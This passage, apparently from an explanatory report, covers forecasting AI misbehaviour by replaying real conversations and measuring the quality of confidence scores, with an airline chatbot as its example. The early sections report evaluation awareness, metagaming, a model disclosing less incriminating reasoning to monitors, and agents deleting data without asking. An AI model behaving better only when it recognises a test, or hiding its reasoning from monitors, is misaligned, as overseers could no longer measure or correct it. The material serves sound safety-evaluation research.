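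Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week within a single model's deployment. The median weekly variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn their conversations from long periods, and concluded that using the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

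### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on that test will be too optimistic. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than questions written by testers do.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. The table compares real and replayed conversations with two groups of conventional safety tests, one for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, and one for reward hacking, where it cheats on tasks.

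| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The classifier also recognised at least 98.9% of the items in each of four ordinary capability tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests largely involved people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

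These results show that replayed conversations gave GPT-5.2 about as few clues as real ones. They do not measure how much this improved the forecasts. The last two measures also depend on the model's written reasoning, so they miss any awareness it does not write down.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests that read or change files and online services, and those files and services may be different by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

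Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. The researchers then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, with instructions to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, so a different judge might still distinguish real from simulated continuations.

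Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks produced misbehaviour rates close to those in real use. This is evidence that the environment was realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model, because the replay used the same model and tasks.

OpenAI has used the method in several of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards applied. The card called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant bias. It also predicted an increase in fabricated facts, but noted that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms. The GPT-5.6 system card has a section on using deployment simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content.

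In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 replayed Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. This interval accounts only for random variation. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, as the judge, now based on Sol, mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time.

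Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But this check misses any awareness that the models don't write down. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor also used that reasoning to judge misbehaviour, so some of the measured improvement could come from Astra disclosing less in its reasoning. OpenAI presents the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

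### Forecasting without the developer's logs

Only OpenAI can check forecasts against its private ChatGPT logs, so its staff produced both the forecasts and the outcomes in this study. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat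 comes from ChatGPT users, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

The airline is in a better position than these outsiders because it owns its customers' messages. Its model also fails often enough that the airline could estimate the failure rate, and see which topics cause trouble, by replaying one month's messages. OpenAI, by contrast, does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The airline's main difficulty would be restoring its records and policies as they stood when each customer wrote, because the correct answer to a question about a cancelled flight is different once the booking system has changed. For its first chatbot, the airline would have only messages written to human staff, and customers may write differently to a machine.

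## How a confidence score is checked against actual errors

Replaying old messages also gives the airline graded replies. It can compare the grades with a confidence score before relying on that score to decide what to send. Researchers mostly use four measures for this comparison, and which score is better can depend on the measure.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.50, with these results:

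| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

The model is overconfident in every group, but its more confident answers are right more often.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

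ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.16. ECE measures only calibration, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.70, the overall accuracy in this example, would produce an ECE of zero.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when the model is usually right. If the airline's model fails on 4% of messages and gives every reply 99% confidence, its ECE is only 0.03, even though that confidence is higher than its 96% accuracy.

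ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of recent models' calibration, therefore also reports the average of confidence minus outcome, which is positive for overconfidence. In the example this is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16, the same as the ECE, because the model is overconfident in all three groups. If it were underconfident in some of them, the errors would partly cancel out and the average would be lower than the ECE.

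Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.92 and gets 98% of them right, then gives another 500 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 92% right. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, all 1,000 answers fall into the top bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.06.

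Models that state their confidence tend to use only a few numbers, which makes the choice of bins matter more. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Most bins are then almost empty, and a small change in the number of bins can move many answers to a different bin.

Researchers group answers into confidence bins in different ways. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers in each bin and uses 11 bins for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. If a score takes only a few values, evaluators can skip the bins and compare confidence with accuracy at each value.

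Bins with few answers make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of about 80%, and the tester divides them into ten bins of ten. Chance alone will produce an ECE of about 0.10, because most bins will have more or fewer than eight correct answers.

Some scores, such as token probabilities, vary continuously. For these scores, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) present a proof in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE accurately in every case, however many answers the tester collects. Accuracy could jump up and down between almost identical scores, and a test may never contain the same score twice. Any estimate therefore has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with the score.

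Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, and multiplies each difference by the next one. If the model is calibrated, these products average about zero. If it is overconfident in some range, the differences there are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. The expected value of the overall average never exceeds the true squared error. But with 1,000 answers, the paper's assumption-free guarantee only places the estimate within about 0.10 of its expected value 95% of the time, and that margin is larger than the squared error in the example, which is 0.0265.

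### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer contributes 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. Lower scores are better. The example's Brier score is 0.2185, slightly worse than the 0.21 the model would have scored by giving its overall accuracy, 0.70, as its confidence in every answer.

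A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why. It splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier = Σ (n_b / n)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The first term measures calibration error and is 0.0265 in the example. The second, called resolution, measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, acc. It is 0.018, and the formula subtracts it because separating right answers from wrong ones is useful. The third term depends only on acc, also called the base rate, and is 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.70 has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. The model's own confidence scores worse because its calibration error, which comes from overconfidence, is larger than its resolution.

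The airline could fix the overconfidence by replacing 0.95 with 0.80, 0.80 with 0.60 and 0.50 with 0.40. This perfect recalibration removes the first term and lowers the Brier score to 0.192. In practice, the airline would have to estimate the replacement values from graded answers.

The Brier score rewards a model for reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, a confidence of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.1825, while a confidence of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.16, the lowest and therefore best possible. Other scoring rules assign points to right and wrong answers for the same purpose.

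Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend strongly on the base rate. If 96% of the airline's replies are right, a constant confidence of 0.96 gets a Brier score of 0.038, which is far better than any score in the example, even though a constant has no resolution.

### AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

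AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Pairing each of the example's 700 right answers with each of its 300 wrong ones gives 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 97,200 pairs and the same confidence in 81,600. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (97,200 + 40,800) / 210,000 = 0.657.

The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains, this curve plots the share of right answers that score above each threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. At a threshold of 0.95, the shares are 69% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. At 0.80, they are 94% and 80%. The area under the line through these points is again 0.657.

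*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Recalibration therefore leaves the AUROC at 0.657, even though it corrects the percentages that employees see.

AUROC can be calculated only when a model gets some answers right and others wrong. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 multiple-choice diagnostic questions correctly, so it had no AUROC. Its average confidence was 0.786, which implies an ECE of 0.214, and its Brier score was 0.063. Both figures reflect underconfidence, since every answer was correct.

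AUROC is imprecise when a model makes only a few errors. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and divided the questions into six fields. A model typically made about 20 errors in a field, and the 95% interval around its AUROC was typically about 0.20 wide. If the airline graded 300 replies and 4% were wrong, it would have only 12 errors for estimating AUROC.

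A confidence score can be useless in one field even when its overall AUROC is well above chance. In Cacioli's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied and professional questions, but 0.485 on natural science, slightly below chance. Such differences between fields were mostly unreliable for individual models, but this one was too large to be explained by sampling noise. The airline should check its score separately on refunds, baggage and other topics if it has enough errors in each.

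### Error rate and coverage

If the airline sends only replies whose confidence reaches a threshold t, two numbers describe the result:

coverage(t) = answers with confidence of at least t / all answers

error rate(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / answers with confidence of at least t

At a threshold of 0.95, the example model answers 60% of the questions and gets 20% of those answers wrong. At 0.80, it answers 90% with an error rate of 26.7%, and at 0.50 it answers everything with an error rate of 30%. Plotting these pairs gives the error-coverage curve, which researchers often call the risk-coverage curve. A score does better on this curve when it ranks wrong answers lowest, because the system can then decline them first.

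The area under this curve (AURC) is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. In the example, the area is about 0.22 if the system breaks ties at random. A constant score would give an area of 0.30, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.05.

Recalibration leaves the curve unchanged too. If the airline tolerates errors in at most 10% of replies, no threshold on this score will meet that limit, because 20% of the answers in the top group are wrong and they all have the same score. The table compares the model's original confidence with a constant and with the recalibrated values.

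| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Error rate at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.16 | 0.2185 | 0.657 | 20% |
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 30% |
| After perfect recalibration | 0 | 0.192 | 0.657 | 20% |

The constant beats the original confidence on ECE and the Brier score, although it is no better than chance for choosing which answers to trust. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme conflict between metrics in a test of 16 methods on trivia questions, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The Ecc method, which compares repeated answers to the same question, had the best ECE (0.41) and Brier score (0.33) but the worst AUROC (0.37) and area under the error-coverage curve. A firm choosing by ECE or Brier score would therefore have picked a method that usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

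Two scores with the same AUROC can also suit different uses. Suppose another set of answers has 700 right and 300 wrong. Score A ranks 210 of the right answers highest and ties the rest. Score B ranks 90 of the wrong answers lowest and ties the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.65. If the airline automated 21% of its messages, it would have no errors with score A and a 23% error rate with score B. At 91%, the error rate would be 29% with score A and still 23% with score B.

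### When the mix of questions changes

All four measures describe a confidence score on a particular set of questions. If the airline adds 1,000 easy questions to the example, and the model answers all of them correctly with a confidence of 0.95, all four measures improve even though the model's confidence on the original questions hasn't changed. ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.055, the Brier score from 0.2185 to 0.1105, and the error rate in the top group from 20% to 7.5%. AUROC rises from 0.657 to 0.741.

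AUROC is less sensitive than ECE to a change in the error rate alone. If every wrong answer in the original example appeared twice, ECE would almost double to 0.31, but AUROC would stay at 0.657 because the distribution of confidence scores among right answers and among wrong answers would not change. In practice, harder or easier questions usually change those distributions too.

The same thing can happen when a new model makes fewer errors. Cacioli found that AUROC rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Of the 321 questions that the older model got wrong with at least 70% confidence, the newer one answered 83% correctly. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Its average confidence was 91% on the 32 questions that only it got wrong. Most of the gain therefore came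 from making fewer confident errors rather than from giving lower confidence to the errors that remained.

Anthropic's Claude Opus improved in a different way between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer version corrected only 35% of the 80 confident errors, but its average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89% to 81%. The AUROC figures alone look similar, so the airline would have to compare both models on the same questions to tell these two kinds of improvement apart.

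### Composite scores

Some researchers combine several measures into one number. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score, which is the average of three components between 0 and 1:

- Calibration is 1 − ECE / ECE_max, where ECE_max is the highest ECE among the models in the comparison.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the questions contain typos, paraphrases or hostile rewording.
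- Uncertainty is (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5.

Salla and colleagues consider a total of at least 0.8 suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, and a total between 0.6 and 0.8 suitable for use with human oversight.

Averaging the components can hide a serious weakness. A model with components of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 scores 0.80 and falls in the top category, although its AUROC is only 0.75. If the airline relied on that model's confidence score to hold back bad replies, many would get through. The composite also leaves out accuracy itself, because robustness measures only how much accuracy a model loses, so a model that is usually wrong could get a high total.

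A model's calibration component depends on which other models are in the comparison. Among the ten open models that Salla and colleagues tested, Falcon-7B had the highest ECE, 0.062, and so got a calibration component of zero. Adding a model with an ECE of 0.124 would raise Falcon-7B's component to 0.5 without any change in its answers.

Some of the published totals also don't match the formula, which readers can see only because the paper lists the components too. Falcon-7B's components of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.41 average 0.31, but the paper reports a total of 0.52. Mistral-7B's components average 0.58, which would put it in the lowest category, but its published total of 0.63 puts it in the middle one.

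### When the labels are wrong

Every measure in this section depends on the grader marking answers correctly. As the τ-bench results showed, a faulty answer key can make a model look overconfident. Suppose 60 of the 120 answers marked wrong in the example's top group were right. With a corrected key, ECE would fall from 0.16 to 0.10, AUROC would rise from 0.657 to 0.747, and the error rate at 60% coverage would halve to 10%.

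Random grading mistakes make any confidence score look less useful. If the grader reversed a random 10% of the example's labels, AUROC would fall from 0.657 to about 0.62. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that mistakes unrelated to the confidence score push AUROC towards 0.5 but do not systematically favour one method over another. They also showed that mistakes related to the score bias the comparison between methods.

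Answer length can make a confidence score seem better at detecting errors than it is. One common score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some automatic graders also penalise long answers because they measure word overlap with a short reference answer. Suppose the reference is "90 days" and the model replies "You can apply within 90 days of travel". The reply contains both reference words, but they make up only a quarter of it. ROUGE-L, a widely used measure of word overlap, gives it 0.4, so a grader with the common threshold of 0.5 would mark it wrong. If the reply's length also gave it a low confidence score, the score would appear to have detected an error.

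Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four models and four sets of questions, and graded the answers in seven ways. The graders included word-overlap measures, measures that compare numerical representations of meaning, and language models acting as judges. The choice of grader changed the ranking of the confidence methods. As a check, the researchers also used answer length alone as a confidence score. Length competed well with the other methods under word-overlap and meaning-comparison graders, but came last when language models did the grading.

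The researchers then had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with these people more closely than the other graders did, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them after checking them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model to judge the answers and produce the confidence scores, because its mistakes could affect both. All the experiments used questions with short, definite answers. A long reply from the airline's model might contain nine correct statements and one wrong one, and a single label of right or wrong would hide that.

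The confidence values can also be faulty. When Cacioli's software couldn't find a confidence value in a model's output, it filled in 50. This happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the first version of the paper reported the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as a peculiarity of the model. On the 518 answers with a genuine confidence value, the AUROC was 0.800.

### Which measure to use

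The right measure depends on what the airline plans to do with the score. The last column gives the result for the 1,000 answers.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If we send only replies above a threshold, how many will be wrong? | Error rate at that threshold | 20% at 0.95 |
| How many messages can we automate with at most 25% errors? | Highest coverage within the limit | 60% |
| Can employees take the displayed percentage literally? | Accuracy at each confidence value, with ECE as a summary | No, "95%" means 80% |
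| How well does the score rank answers if we haven't chosen a threshold? | AUROC | 0.657 |
| Which score gives better probabilities for weighing costs case by case? | Brier score on the same questions | Recalibrated, 0.192 against 0.2185 |

The first two rows matter most for an airline that either sends a reply or passes the message to an employee. These figures are also estimates. With 120 errors in 600 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 17% to 23%.

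## Confidence read from token probabilities and internal activations

For every token it writes, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to assign the token a probability. The airline can derive a confidence score from either with little computation beyond generating the reply.

### The probability of a sentence

The sequence probability of a reply is the chance that the model would write exactly that reply when sampling from its own token probabilities. It is their product:

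P(reply | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and p_t is the probability of token t given the prompt and all earlier tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.35 and one of 40 tokens has 0.015. The length-normalised form takes the T-th root of the product, which gives 0.9 in both cases:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

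Neither formula accounts for the different ways a model can word the same fact. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to a refund question give the correct answer of 90 days, split evenly among four wordings, and 40% give 30 days, always in the same words. Each correct wording then has a sequence probability of 15%, while the wrong reply has 40%.

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings fixes that comparison. Methods such as semantic entropy do this by sampling replies and grouping them by meaning. But the total only measures how often the model gives an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model could give an outdated deadline 95% of the time.

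The wording problem is smaller when the reply has to be one of a few labels. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels. If a model gives "Yes" 30%, "No" 10% and the rest to invalid answers, its normalised confidence in "Yes" is 75%. Across seven test sets, this step raised the average AUROC of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 0.54 to 0.75, while that of another open model, GLM-4 9B, stayed at about 0.79.

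### Asking the model to judge its own answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to turn any answer into a choice between labels. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True). This after-the-fact confidence was better calibrated when the prompt contained more worked examples. They also trained models to give an in-advance estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

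Xie and colleagues, who work at Amazon, use a version of P(True) that needs no examples. The model answers the question and then gets the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." The software reads the probabilities of both words at the first token and calculates:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This method takes one extra token per reply. The researchers used it for mathematics and trivia, and normalised label probabilities for four other datasets with fixed options. Average AUROC for five open models ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so the scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well. But they were poorly calibrated as probabilities, with average calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.26.

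Xie and colleagues sorted trivia answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. In the top six groups, average confidence rounded to 100.0%, although accuracy rose from 45% in the lowest of the six to 94% in the highest. The scores that separated these answers differed by amounts too small to show in a rounded percentage, so an airline that stored them as whole-number percentages would lose most of this information.

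### Why later training changes the numbers

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. Xie and colleagues argue that each stage's effect on confidence depends on what that stage rewards.

Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right 70% of the time, and it has to learn when to reply "Yes" to the question of whether its answer is correct. Call its probability of "Yes" p. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies, both penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. The average penalty is

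−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The model does best by matching the true frequency.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the model produce replies and makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1, so the model scores highest by always replying "Yes", and its probability no longer reflects the 70%. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Its penalty depends on how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two replies, so it can push the preferred reply's probability towards 1.

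To test the argument, they trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data, with 5,000 examples per task. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
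| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The effect of supervised fine-tuning is large and fits the theory. Xie and colleagues also state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. Calibration error fell under both methods, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. That can't explain the result on the trivia questions, where GRPO barely changed accuracy but cut calibration error from 0.255 to 0.191.

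The reward formula better explains the trivia results. The reward is higher for "Yes" when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and for "No" when it is more likely to be wrong. A model trained on this reward should therefore switch from very low to very high confidence at about 50% accuracy. After GRPO, average confidence was 1% in the fifth group of trivia answers, where the model got 44% right, and 96% in the sixth, where it got 67% right. Before GRPO, the released model also switched between extremes, but too early, at an accuracy of roughly 30%.

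The experiment also started with a model that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much damage the reinforcement learning did. Because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, it shows only that supervised fine-tuning can repair such a model on the kinds of questions used in the fine-tuning.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple compared the calibration of base models with that of the assistants built from them. They sampled many replies to each question, used another model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the most common answer's share of the replies as the confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they replied with a word or a sentence, but the assistant versions were not reliably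 calibrated in any style of reply.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by how pretraining works. If a model assigned 70% probability to its top answer on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering that figure would be an easy way to reduce its training loss, so pretraining should make the correction. But this is possible only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. As the theory predicts, a base model's calibration also broke down when it reasoned step by step before answering. They proved one step of the argument in full and the others only in part.

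The finding for assistants agrees with older evidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that calibration error rose after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning need not raise calibration error if the reward also depends on calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that encourages the model's repeated answers to agree when they are right and discourages agreement when they are wrong.

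In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, better calibration mainly gave the operator more control over how often a model looked up documents. Qwen3-4B did so only when its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the released model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, which improved calibration, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%. When each model looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by similar amounts: 7.9 points for the released model and 8.3 for the fine-tuned one.

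### Reading the model's internal state

A model passes text through dozens of layers before it picks a token. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations or a hidden state. The model computes its token probabilities from the last of these lists, so the activations contain all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very small model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. Its consistent answers gave no sign of doubt, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

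A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, store the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the marks. A common linear probe calculates

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because this is a single weighted sum, it takes almost no time to run.

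Some probes read the activations once there is an answer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) derives a direction from fifty question-and-answer triples instead of training a classifier. Scoring answers by how far their activations lie along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.69, better than the log-probability baseline.

Other probes use only the question, so they give a confidence before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built such probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all since replaced by newer versions. They averaged each model's activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, then scored new questions by where their activations fell along the line between the two averages. They trained the probes only on trivia questions and then tested them on other subjects.

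| Test questions | Example | Average AUROC | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (held out) | Name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | Country in which Hungerford lies | 0.84 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | Birth year of Thabo Mbeki | 0.75 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | Winner of a gymnastics event in 1948 | 0.66 | 0.59–0.77 |
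| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Word problem about sales over two months | 0.56 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probes needed only about 160 labeled questions for robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000. The confidence the models stated before answering had an average AUROC of only 0.57 on trivia. An assessor that saw only the question text scored 0.81 on trivia, slightly better than the probes, but did worse than they did on the other factual subjects.

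Probes often gave high scores to questions that the models got slightly wrong. One model said A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, though its probe had given the question one of the highest scores. The model knew roughly when Milne lived, but approximate knowledge doesn't help a customer who needs an exact deadline.

On word problems, the probes trained on trivia performed close to chance. Probes trained on mathematics can do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report average AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.85 for three small Qwen models on three sets of mathematics problems. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests.

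Some of this performance comes from visible features of the question. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 in the programming study. In one of Lugoloobi and colleagues' programming tests, a simple predictor based on the words in the task reached 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the probe. The airline should therefore compare a probe with these simple predictors before it pays for access to a model's activations.

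Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems for which they had students' results. The activations predicted how hard a problem was for people (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). The researchers could still use the model-specific predictions to send each problem to a model likely to solve it, which matched the accuracy of the best single model on one mathematics test at up to 70% lower cost.

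### How well probes transfer

The airline's messages will differ from the questions a supplier used to build a probe. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes on data increasingly different from the test questions. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved as the system rejected its least confident answers. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance, and negative scores are worse than chance. The table gives results for short answers by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

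| Training data | Simple probe on a middle layer | Two-layer attention probe | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

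Sequence probability needs no training, so its score stays the same. On short answers outside the original dataset, it beat every probe except one hybrid method (0.59 in the second row) that combines a probe with sequence probability. The two probes in the table performed equally well on familiar questions but very differently on others, so a buyer could not have used a test on the training dataset to choose between them.

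This doesn't necessarily contradict the successful transfer from trivia to questions about cities, since both are sets of short factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed that a probe can beat the other methods they tried for predicting correctness before the model answers. They didn't test whether it also beats sequence probability, which needs no extra computation but is available only after the model answers.

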